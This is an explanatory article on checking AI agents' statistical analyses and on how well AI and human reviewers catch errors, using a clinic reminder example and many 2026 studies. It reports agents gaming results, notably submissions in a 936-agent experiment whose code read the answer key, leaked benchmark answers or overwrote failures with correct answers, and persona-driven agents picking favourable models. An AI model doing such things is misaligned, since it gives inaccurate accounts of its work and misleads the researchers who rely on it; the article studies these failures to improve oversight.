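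The reviewers also worked from a structured summary of each analysis rather than its code, and an AI agent had already repaired some of the statistical methods. They could object to a poor choice of control variables, but they couldn't have seen a coding error such as a join that counted people twice. "No major methodological errors" therefore means the method looked acceptable as described.

The finding still matters because most readers of a published paper see little more than that summary. Two analyses can both look acceptable and be free of coding errors, yet reach opposite conclusions. A reader then needs to know how many other reasonable analyses would have given a different answer.

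Other studies suggest that this is a general problem. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that agents with different models and personas reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), 20 runs of Claude Code on the immigration question averaged 53 estimates each, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for human teams. An agent that produces more estimates has more to choose from when it writes the report.

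### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with many other analyses of the same data. For the immigration question, they collected every model the agents had tried, added runs with a neutral persona, and removed those that failed the AI review. Of the 4,392 models that remained, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method added more uncertainty than the sampling of people.

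They call their measure of how unusual a result is the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If 2% of the analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, m would be 0.04. When Miao and colleagues applied the measure to the human teams' analyses, 40% of the statistically significant ones had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses. Selective reporting by the human teams could explain the difference. But the human teams may also have had good reasons to use methods that the agents seldom tried. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never used.

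Building the comparison set cost about $100, so the method is affordable. But a low m-value isn't evidence of an error. Suppose 98 of 100 agents make the faulty join in the clinic study and report a difference of 4.3 points, while two report the correct 2 points. The correct result then has an m-value of 0.04 and looks suspicious.

### Tests with a known answer

Another kind of test is to run the analysis on data for which the answer is already known. Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The gap between the opposing personas was still 0.8 points, 40% of the original, so it must have come from the agents' choices.

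Physicists use simulated data in a similar way. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) describe in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* how simulations let physicists test an entire analysis under precisely known conditions before they use real data. They also warn that a simulation that doesn't reflect reality can bias everything that follows.

The test data need to contain whatever would trigger the error. Suppose someone tests the clinic script by randomly reassigning which of the 2,000 appointments were missed. The true difference between the clinics is now about zero, and the script also outputs about zero, because patients with two phone numbers no longer miss fewer appointments than others. The script passes the test even though it still counts 400 appointments twice.

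A better test keeps that pattern. Suppose both groups of clinics miss 200 of their 1,000 appointments, and patients with two numbers again account for 400 appointments and 40 missed ones at the reminder clinics. The correct difference between the groups is zero. The script counts those 400 appointments twice, so it finds 240 missed out of 1,400, or 17.1%, and reports that reminders cut missed appointments by 2.9 points.

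A planted effect tests whether the analysis recovers a change of known size. Someone could randomly pick 50 of the 180 missed appointments at the reminder clinics in the real data and mark them as attended. The difference between the clinics should then grow by 5 points, but with the faulty join it would grow by only about 4.4.

A placebo outcome is one that the treatment can't have affected, such as appointments missed in the year before the reminders began. If the script finds a benefit in that year too, the cause might be an error in the join or an existing difference between the clinics. A reimplementation would correct the join but not remove the existing difference, so testing a placebo outcome can expose a problem that a correct count wouldn't.

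### Fixing the choices first

Known-answer tests work best when nobody can adjust the analysis afterwards to get a preferred result. In blind analysis, physicists settle their method before they see the real answer. They might hide the part of the data where a new particle would show up, or add a secret number to a measurement and remove it only at the end.

The simplest version for an agent is to leave the outcome data out of its folder. In the clinic study, the agent could write and test its code with made-up values in the "missed" column and get the real values only after someone has saved the final code. Telling the agent not to look at the column would be a weaker safeguard.

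The near-zero gap in the first round of Miao and colleagues' experiment suggests that hiding the results would help. But when the researchers specified in advance only which effect every agent had to estimate, similar gaps remained, because the agents could still choose the sample, the control variables and the statistical model.

A written plan also needs checking against the code. In the study of eye data, agents included the number of injections in their model even though the plan excluded it. A blind analysis can also contain an ordinary coding error. The clinic agent would make the same faulty join with the outcome hidden, although a checker could still notice that 1,000 appointments had become 1,400.

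### Making refutation part of the work

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could fail. When an agent writes software, each attempt has to run and pass tests, which eliminates many wrong versions, but more analysis of a fixed dataset usually produces more plausible explanations without ruling any out. They argue that someone has to run an experiment to rule explanations out.

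They therefore want researchers to treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until experiments confirm them. Until then, they want every claim to come with the best attempt to refute it. Journals would require a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers would use agents to try to disprove its main conclusion.

In one demonstration of the danger, two agents analyzed the same US health survey, and each found what it was asked to find. One was asked for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no link. The first found that each extra 10 units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second found essentially no change.

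The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent reported its estimate per single unit. Converted to 10 units, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise, but its result is compatible with the link the first one found. The example still shows that two agents can write opposite headlines from the same data.

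Fa and Culjak base their case largely on the time and money that agents save. Researchers used to skip attempts at refutation because they took time, they argue, but an agent that can produce an analysis for almost nothing can produce a refutation just as cheaply. Miao and colleagues, for example, paid only about $1.68 for each agent's 100 models, which took about 15 minutes.

Interpreting the refutations takes more work. If an agent runs many checks, a sound result can easily fail one of them by chance, and someone then has to decide whether the failure matters. An agent told to break a claim can also search for a model that breaks it, just as the agents with personas found models that suited their beliefs. The researchers would need to choose the checks and decide what counts as failure before seeing the results.

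Statistical methods can limit false positives. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, an agent system that runs a series of refutation tests while controlling the overall false positive rate. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. But it tests claims only against existing databases, so Fa and Culjak don't consider it a substitute for new experiments.

Those experiments are the hardest part of the proposal to carry out, because the health service would have to choose at random which patients receive reminders, then wait months for the results. A trial like that would rule out existing differences between clinics as an explanation, which no reanalysis of the old data can fully do. The agent analysing the trial could still count some appointments twice when joining them to the phone numbers.

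## How well do AI reviewers find errors in an analysis?

An AI reviewer can look for errors, such as a faulty join, before anyone suspects them. When researchers plant a single error in an economics paper, the best AI reviewers now find it nearly every time. They find a smaller share when a paper has several errors, and some of the problems they report aren't real. Results also depend heavily on what material the reviewer gets and whether it has to run anything.

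### A review that tries to refute the result

In an adversarial review, the reviewer's job is to show that the result is wrong. For the clinic study, the steps could be these:

1. The health service opens a new session, preferably with a different model from the one that wrote the analysis.
2. It gives the reviewer the original question, the report, the code, the logs and the raw data, along with the means to run code. It leaves out the author's reassurances, such as a note that the agent has verified the 15.7%.
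3. It tells the reviewer to assume that the main conclusion is false and find out why. It also lists some compulsory checks, such as counting the rows before and after every join.
4. For each finding, the reviewer has to identify the faulty line or sentence, supply a calculation that demonstrates the problem, and work out the effect on the conclusion.
5. The agent that wrote the analysis corrects the error or shows why the finding is mistaken.
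6. A person looks at both sides and decides.

In a good finding, the reviewer would report that the join turned 2,000 appointments into 2,400 rows and include a script that lists the duplicates and calculates the corrected share of 18.0%. A manager could check the finding in minutes by looking up two or three of those appointments in the original table. If the reviewer wrote only that duplicates "may not have been handled properly", the manager would have to investigate.

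Requiring evidence also protects against the weak findings that a reviewer is likely to produce when told to find fault. A list of findings is also more useful than a grade. In Nguyen and Bagci's test, AI reviewers often quoted a planted wrong number but barely lowered the paper's score.

Asking the author to reply is an easy way to expose a reviewer's false finding, but the author can also defend a real mistake plausibly. The clinic agent might argue that patients with two phone numbers should count twice because they received two texts. Someone then has to remember that the question was about appointments and reject the argument.

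The studies described below tested parts of this procedure, not the whole of it.

### Planted errors

Two research groups measured recall with seeded errors in 2026 and got rather different results. The higher figure comes from *Verifying the Verifiers*, by the University of Zurich economists Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026). Between January and April, their project used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies. Having experts review every paper would have cost too much, so they needed an AI reviewer and a way to measure its reliability.

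Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 80 reviewer set-ups on types of error listed in a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which covers errors that a policy evaluation can contain. Suppose a paper describes downloading census data, running a particular regression and finding an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A good reviewer should catch any part of that description that is false.

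Eighteen months earlier, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. If each of the 1,000 papers contained exactly one such error, the February models would miss about 170 and Codex 5.6 Sol about 10.

The lowest price for 50% recall also fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price for 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Groups of mostly open-weight models were especially good value. A health service that couldn't justify paying for an AI review in 2025 could probably afford several now.

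The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error of a type in the codebook. Recall fell when a paper contained two errors, although that test covered only 18 of the set-ups and left out some of the newest models. This matters because errors in agents' work tend to occur together. In *Into the Unknown*, the papers that failed on integrity averaged between two and three kinds of failure each.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also had an expert judge whether findings were valid, but only for an earlier leading reviewer, Codex 5.5. The 99% therefore has no matching precision figure.

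Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found the reviewers' confidence scores too unreliable to use for deciding which papers could skip human review. If the scores were well calibrated, about 95% of the verdicts given with 95% confidence would be right, and people could concentrate on the papers where the reviewer was unsure.

The lower figures come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each altered copy normally had four errors: a misrepresented citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a general problem such as a contradiction between sections. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed second decimal, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100.

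The study tested twelve reviewers, most of them with two prompts. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a journal referee's report, and the other was a 978-line set of instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors that the main systems found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, full instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, full instructions |
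|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical, the researchers' own system | – | 70.6% | – | 76.7% |

Even the best of these is well short of 99%. The CRED leader is a newer model than any in the table, it had to find one error per paper instead of four, and the errors were of different kinds. No one has run both tests with the same model, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

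Some of the more serious errors were harder to find than trivial ones. Among the general problems in the machine-learning papers, the reviewers caught 71% of the subtle errors, such as typos and repeated words. They caught only 45% of the errors at the next level of severity, which included methods that didn't match the results and references to evidence that didn't exist. Those are much closer to the mistakes that agents make, so a long list of typos from an AI reviewer doesn't show that the analysis is sound.

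AI judges decided whether each review had identified the planted error. A researcher checked 132 of those decisions by hand, all on one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the judges said the review had found the error and the researcher disagreed, so the true detection rates may be slightly lower than those in the table.

### Making the reviewer do the checks

The two Claude Code rows show how much the instructions matter, since the model and tools were the same. With the one-sentence prompt in astrophysics, the agent read each paper and replied without writing any scripts, although it could have. It found fewer errors than the same model without tools (28.8% against 36.7%). With the full instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts, and its recall more than doubled.

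Even with the full instructions, Claude Code didn't do everything. It could download the papers that an astrophysics preprint cited but never did, and it caught 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47%. Similarly, Nguyen and Bagci's number checker made no reliable difference until it ran automatically.

Requiring the models to read the source gave no clear advantage in machine learning, where they seem to know the literature well enough to recognise many misattributed methods from memory. Reading the source helps more when the subject is obscure, and most organisations' internal data are very obscure.

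Skepthical's main weakness was in choosing what to check. Its numerical checker caught 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the system found in astrophysics, and it missed the other nine because it never selected those statements. A person can partly make up for this by naming the claims that matter most, which for the clinic study would be the two shares of missed appointments and the two totals used to calculate them.

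Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error with a brief example of each, and it produced most of the improvement in recall. But in astrophysics, 17% to 27% of the single models' findings on unaltered papers were clearly false with the short prompt, compared with 3% to 6% with the full 978 lines of instructions. Few people will write instructions that long, so the short prompt is a reasonable choice for somebody with time to deal with the extra false alarms.

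### Reading the text or running the code

The reviewers in that audit saw the papers without the authors' code or data. The AI reviewer in Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's experiment did no better than chance under the same restriction.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a research platform. In the experiment, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, sharing code and data, and reviewing each other's work. Most studies were about small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

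In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. Its AI referees produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 revised versions, in which the authors had disclosed the limitation. The objection still had some basis, since disclosing a weakness doesn't remove it. But these referees could hardly tell whether the authors had dealt with a problem honestly, which an editor needs to know.

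When the referees stopped working because the journal's credit had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found that the code in each did not match the submission's claims. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

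Agents also recomputed the main findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. That check would miss a script that overwrites failed attempts and saves them as successes, because the saved files would already contain the error.

The text-only reviews were most useful as a source of things to test. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of these, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned the study's main conclusion. A major criticism was therefore a serious warning, but nobody could have known which ones to act on without running the scripts. Testing only the criticisms that the referees labeled major would have missed some of the worst problems.

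The agents were less reliable at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed.

### What scientists made of AI reviews

Human experts also value AI reviewers that read code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI agents, which could read the supplementary files and any submitted code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

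| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more likely to matter. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine. The limit could have helped the AI reviewers in this comparison, since a reviewer who can make only five criticisms will probably leave out the trivial ones.

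In one case, GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a physics paper with the authors' code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. None of the other reviewers had noticed this problem. The scientist who judged the criticism was impressed, and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

Reviewers commonly made the false criticism that something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on future air pollution in China hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, but the correction was in the methods section, with its own equation. Kim and colleagues counted 37 comments from the scientists about this kind of mistake, and they think the agents lose track of such details when they have to read many files. The evidence rule in an adversarial review should therefore also require a reviewer who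 reports that something is missing to say where it searched.

The scientists complained even more often (54 comments) that a criticism ignored what is normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its result. The expert replied that CERN keeps those files internally and that nobody in the field expects authors to share them. The criticism wasn't evidence of an error in the paper, though an outsider might well have agreed with it.

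### False alarms and the 872 astrophysics errors

For most AI reviewers in Zubeldia and colleagues' audit, fewer than 10% of findings on papers with no planted errors were clearly false. This figure doesn't count ambiguous findings as false, so the share that would waste a reader's time is probably higher.

Findings about mathematics were false much more often. Among the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. However, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge these findings for every system, including Skepthical. If the module makes mistakes, both these high rates and Skepthical's low overall rate of false findings, 3% to 4%, could be wrong.

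False alarms cause more trouble when someone publishes them unchecked. In November 2026, a project by Casey Handmer reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of these were the AI's own mistakes.

The project's announcement described an audit of 50,000 papers, but as Durrett points out, nearly all of them were only screened for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and this shallow screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, made up of the 200 most cited and a larger group chosen in a second pass. That is about 1.3 "major errors" per paper, which is high enough that the reviewer's accuracy should have been checked before anyone blamed the field.

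Durrett is a computer scientist, so he asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few findings about papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper that simulated how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies relates to their mass. Astronomers have several ways of estimating those amounts from a galaxy's light, and the AI objected that the simulations matched observations only if one used different methods for different periods.

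Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but had supporting evidence, and he didn't consider it an error. He also found the AI's proposed correction barely readable and too dependent on a single method that the field avoids relying on. Torrey is an author of one of the papers that the project cited against the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it. His objection resembles the scientists' most common complaint in Kim and colleagues' study, that the AI had treated a debatable choice of wording as a serious fault.

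A few examples can't show how many of the 872 findings are false, and Torrey chose papers he already knew. Specialists would have to judge a random sample to estimate that number. But the project had called all 872 major errors, and a few bad entries near the top of the list are enough to make that description indefensible. Durrett mainly complains that experts ended up spending their time correcting the AI.

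One mathematician had much better results. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his own research areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed all five. One was a paper he had co-written, where the mistake was in a calculation he had long doubted.

Five correct flags out of five is encouraging, but a reviewer that raises many false alarms could also get this result. If only 55% of its flags were correct, it would still have a 5% chance of getting five right in a row (0.55^5). The more important difference is that Castillo-Ramirez checked every flag before publishing anything and knew the subject well enough to do so. Whether a proof contains an error is also usually easier to settle than whether a simulation "matches" observations.

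### Errors that nobody planted

To measure recall on natural errors, researchers need a list of known ones. They can use papers that authors have withdrawn with an explanation, or comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. If a reviewer finds a real error that isn't on the list, the finding may be counted as a false alarm.

Kim and colleagues checked AI reviews against a list of criticisms by human reviewers. In the benchmark they built from their study, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94%, but its recall was only 27%, far below CRED's 99%. Recall here is the share of the human reviewers' good criticisms that the AI also made. Two human reviewers of the same paper seldom make the same criticisms either. On average, one made only 26% of the other's. An AI reviewer can therefore score low on this benchmark and still find plenty of real problems.

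Limiting the number of criticisms also lowered recall. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit from five to fifteen per paper, GPT-5.4's recall rose to 42%, with no loss of precision. Anyone commissioning an adversarial review should ask for every finding that meets the evidence rule, not just the top five.

The precision figures may be too high for some models, because the benchmark uses an AI judge in place of the 45 scientists. The judge accepted 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, while the scientists had accepted 60%. The benchmark leaves out a few of the papers, but that can't explain a gap of 29 points. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the gap was only about 3 points, so the judge may be particularly lenient towards some models. A precision of 94% from this judge could be much lower if experts assessed the same criticisms.

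### Several reviewers with the same blind spot

AI reviews are cheap, so an obvious way to catch more errors is to commission several. This works well if the reviewers miss different errors. Suppose an analysis has 100 errors and each reviewer misses 20. If the misses are independent, three reviewers together will miss about one error (100 × 0.2^3 = 0.8). But if no current model notices ten of the errors, adding more AI reviewers won't catch those ten.

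The same problem affects votes on whether a finding is correct. If the mistakes of n judges have an average correlation of r, their combined vote is worth roughly as much as this number of independent votes:

independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If nine judges have a correlation of 0.4, they are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.4), or about two, independent judges. Adding more barely helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5. The 0.4 is assumed for illustration, and the real correlation will depend on the models and the task.

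There is good evidence that AI reviewers resemble each other. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, and found that both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from human reviewers. Part of that gap comes from the AI reviews being shorter, because two short lists of the main problems will match more often than two long lists. But the three AI reviewers came from different companies, so choosing different developers doesn't make reviewers independent. Maier also reports shared blind spots in the experiment with 936 agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models.

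An AI reviewer and a human reviewer overlapped in only 5% of pairs, hardly more than two human reviewers did. No human had made about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a group of people therefore produces many more new criticisms than adding a third AI reviewer to two others. Where only AI reviewers are available, giving them different jobs may help more than repeating the same request. For example, one could recount the appointments from the raw data while another looks for definitions that don't match the health service's question.

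Shared blind spots also make it harder to tell whether research is improving. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger compares the results of AI searches for counterexamples (cases where a claim is false) in new mathematics papers. Among 656 papers from before August 2026, about 6% had a major error, one that required reworking a central claim. Among 137 papers from August and September, only two did (1.5%), compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate.

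Many mathematicians have told Gehrunger that they now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which could well explain the drop. But if they use models similar to the one in the test, they will have removed mainly the errors that the test can detect. The drop may overstate how much the papers improved, because neither count would include errors that those models overlook.

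## How many errors do human reviewers find, and what helps them?

When researchers plant errors in a paper, the average human reviewer finds about three in ten of them, and training barely raises that share. Giving reviewers an AI assistant that can search the agent's run record looks much more promising, though the best evidence comes from only eight people. Making an agent's work easier to read may make people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more.

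### Three errors out of nine

Gusev and Bernal Neira report that reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in a manuscript. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes such a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, and 607 of the journal's reviewers received all three.

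The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors in each. After the first paper, two of the three groups received training, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it had only small effects.

The reviewers found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject one. Reviewers who didn't reject also found fewer errors overall, so a favourable review may mean only that the reviewer missed the problems.

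Planted errors could be harder or easier to spot than natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (2015) cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of real deficiencies in the reporting of randomised trials. Reporting deficiencies aren't necessarily errors, but the figure gives no reason to think that reviewers do better when errors aren't planted.

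Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviews ten randomised trials. In the one that measured error detection, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of about half an error (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). This may be the *BMJ* trial again, judging by the number of planted errors, so the two results shouldn't count as separate evidence. Cochrane also found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference.

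Making reviewers work through a checklist may help more than reminding them that it exists. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), trained junior researchers who used an online tool to check trial reports item by item detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The tool covered whether a report included the information it should, which doesn't establish that the information is correct.

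A second or third reviewer should also help, since Kim and colleagues' study suggests that human reviewers overlap less with each other than AI reviewers do. Three people who each find 30% of the errors would together find about 66% if their misses were independent. The real gain is probably smaller, because reviewers notice some errors, such as biased randomisation, more often than others.

None of these reviewers was checking an agent's analysis. The closest figure so far comes from Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, where human-only teams found an average of 1.70 major errors, but calculating recall would require a full list of the errors in those papers.

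### What people do when they check AI work

Most people's checks are informal. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from researchers who program, most of them at US universities. Each account described one recent task and how the researcher had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable.

Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code. Inspecting the output, reading the code and looking at plots were the next most common answers. Only 3% (about 16 accounts) mentioned automated tests, and 2% (about 11) mentioned review by another person. Experienced programmers used much the same checks as beginners.

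These figures include only what people wrote down. Someone who described looking at a plot must also have run the code, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't count that unless the account said so. They also counted a phrase like "I tested the suggestion" as running the code rather than as testing it, so they may have missed a few real tests. The accounts date from July and August 2025 and cover chatbots and code completion as well as agents. Review by a colleague would still be rare even if the figures missed many cases.

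Running the code is only a surface check. The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably linked to which checks they reported, and was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

The order in which people check also matters. Gu and colleagues, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, observed 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated analyses. The analysts began by asking what the tool had done. When something looked off, they turned to whether the result made sense.

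That order would work badly for the clinic report. An analyst who asked what the agent did would learn that it joined appointments to phone numbers by patient, which sounds sensible for a study of text messages. The result, 15.7%, is also a believable share of missed appointments. Nothing would prompt the analyst to compare row counts, so that check belongs in every review, even when the result looks plausible.

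*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) describes what scientists would like to check. Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models, interviewed 17 people in the natural, applied and social sciences. Several already compare AI answers with the original publications instead of accepting summaries. They worried about confident answers that contain subtle errors, and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

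Ai2 concludes from these interviews that checking the final answer isn't enough, and that a researcher may also have to find out what the agent left out, whether it used the method it was given, and what it looked at along the way. Omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because reading the report more carefully won't reveal a study the agent never mentioned. Ai2 proposes testing agents for this directly, for example by measuring whether a literature review overlooks contradictory evidence. The scientists came from a network built through Ai2's earlier surveys, so their answers are useful for identifying concerns but not for estimating how common they are.

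One interviewee, an early-career biologist, limits their use of AI while learning skills they hope to teach. If fewer people learn to do analyses themselves, fewer will be able to check them later.

### A clearer display, and more confidence in wrong answers

People miss things in an agent's list of steps, even though the list should help them review its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents.

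In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three reached the right answer.

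Reading the log didn't always help. One participant ordering a pizza also asked for two side dishes. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

The second study compared three kinds of summary that the researchers had made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification, which also took the longest. Each format was tested on a different set of three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

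Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but a step in a sensible plan can still be badly executed. The flowchart shows little except the process, which may be why it did worst.

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of each set was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but a breakdown reconstructed from the published averages is less encouraging.

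| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display saved about 40 seconds on each error that people found, but it didn't help them find more errors. Accuracy rose only because people no longer rejected two correct answers.

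The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a correct one, so a low confidence rating was a useful warning. With the new display, that difference disappeared. Each figure is based on only 11 wrong acceptances, and the confidence interval for the increase barely excludes zero, so the result needs to be replicated with more people.

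The ticks may have contributed. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. A tick from a separate check would be more informative. Participants also tended to check the parts whose correctness was easy to judge, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

Other parts of the design seem worth keeping. Participants liked the list of assumptions, and some in the second study used it to find errors. For the clinic study, such a list might include the assumption that each row of the joined table was one appointment, which a manager could question without reading any code. Participants also valued seeing when the agent had failed to find something.

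### One hour with an audit agent

Another approach is to let reviewers ask questions about the run record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent that saves its state, code and results after every query. An audit agent, an AI reviewer with access to this record, answers a person's questions and points to the evidence. In the version the human reviewers used, it could read the record but not change or rerun anything.

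To test it, the researchers generated a paper from one of their agent's runs, a project on predicting how mutations affect proteins. Language models suggested 75 errors that would make the paper misrepresent the code or the logs. The researchers removed duplicates, errors that were too easy to find, and errors that would be almost impossible to find in the time available, which left 36.

Eight people, randomly split into two groups of four, then had an hour each to find errors. One group had the paper and the code, and could search for keywords but not use AI. The other group also had the run record and the audit agent.

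| | Paper and code only | With the run record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported by the group | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per person, of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The group without the audit agent found one planted error between them in four hours of work. The group with the agent found 14 times as many per person, but that ratio depends heavily on the single finding, and a second one would have halved it. The agent still probably helped, since chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result.

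The experiment can't show whether the AI assistant or the fuller record produced the benefit, because the second group had both. An ordinary coding agent given the same files might have done as well. The researchers also built the tool they were testing, and they used language models to write the errors, which could make those errors easier for another language model to recognise.

Even with the audit agent, people found less than 10% of the planted errors. This result isn't comparable to the *BMJ* reviewers' 30%, because the researchers in this test had removed the easy errors and few people could investigate and write up 36 problems in an hour. The comparison between the groups is more informative than either group's recall.

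Nineteen of the audit group's 33 findings matched no planted error. Some may have been real mistakes in the agent's paper and others false alarms, so the group's precision can't be calculated from these counts. The reviewers didn't just copy the audit agent's claims. One challenged a supposed statistical inconsistency by pointing to a figure, and the audit agent withdrew the claim.

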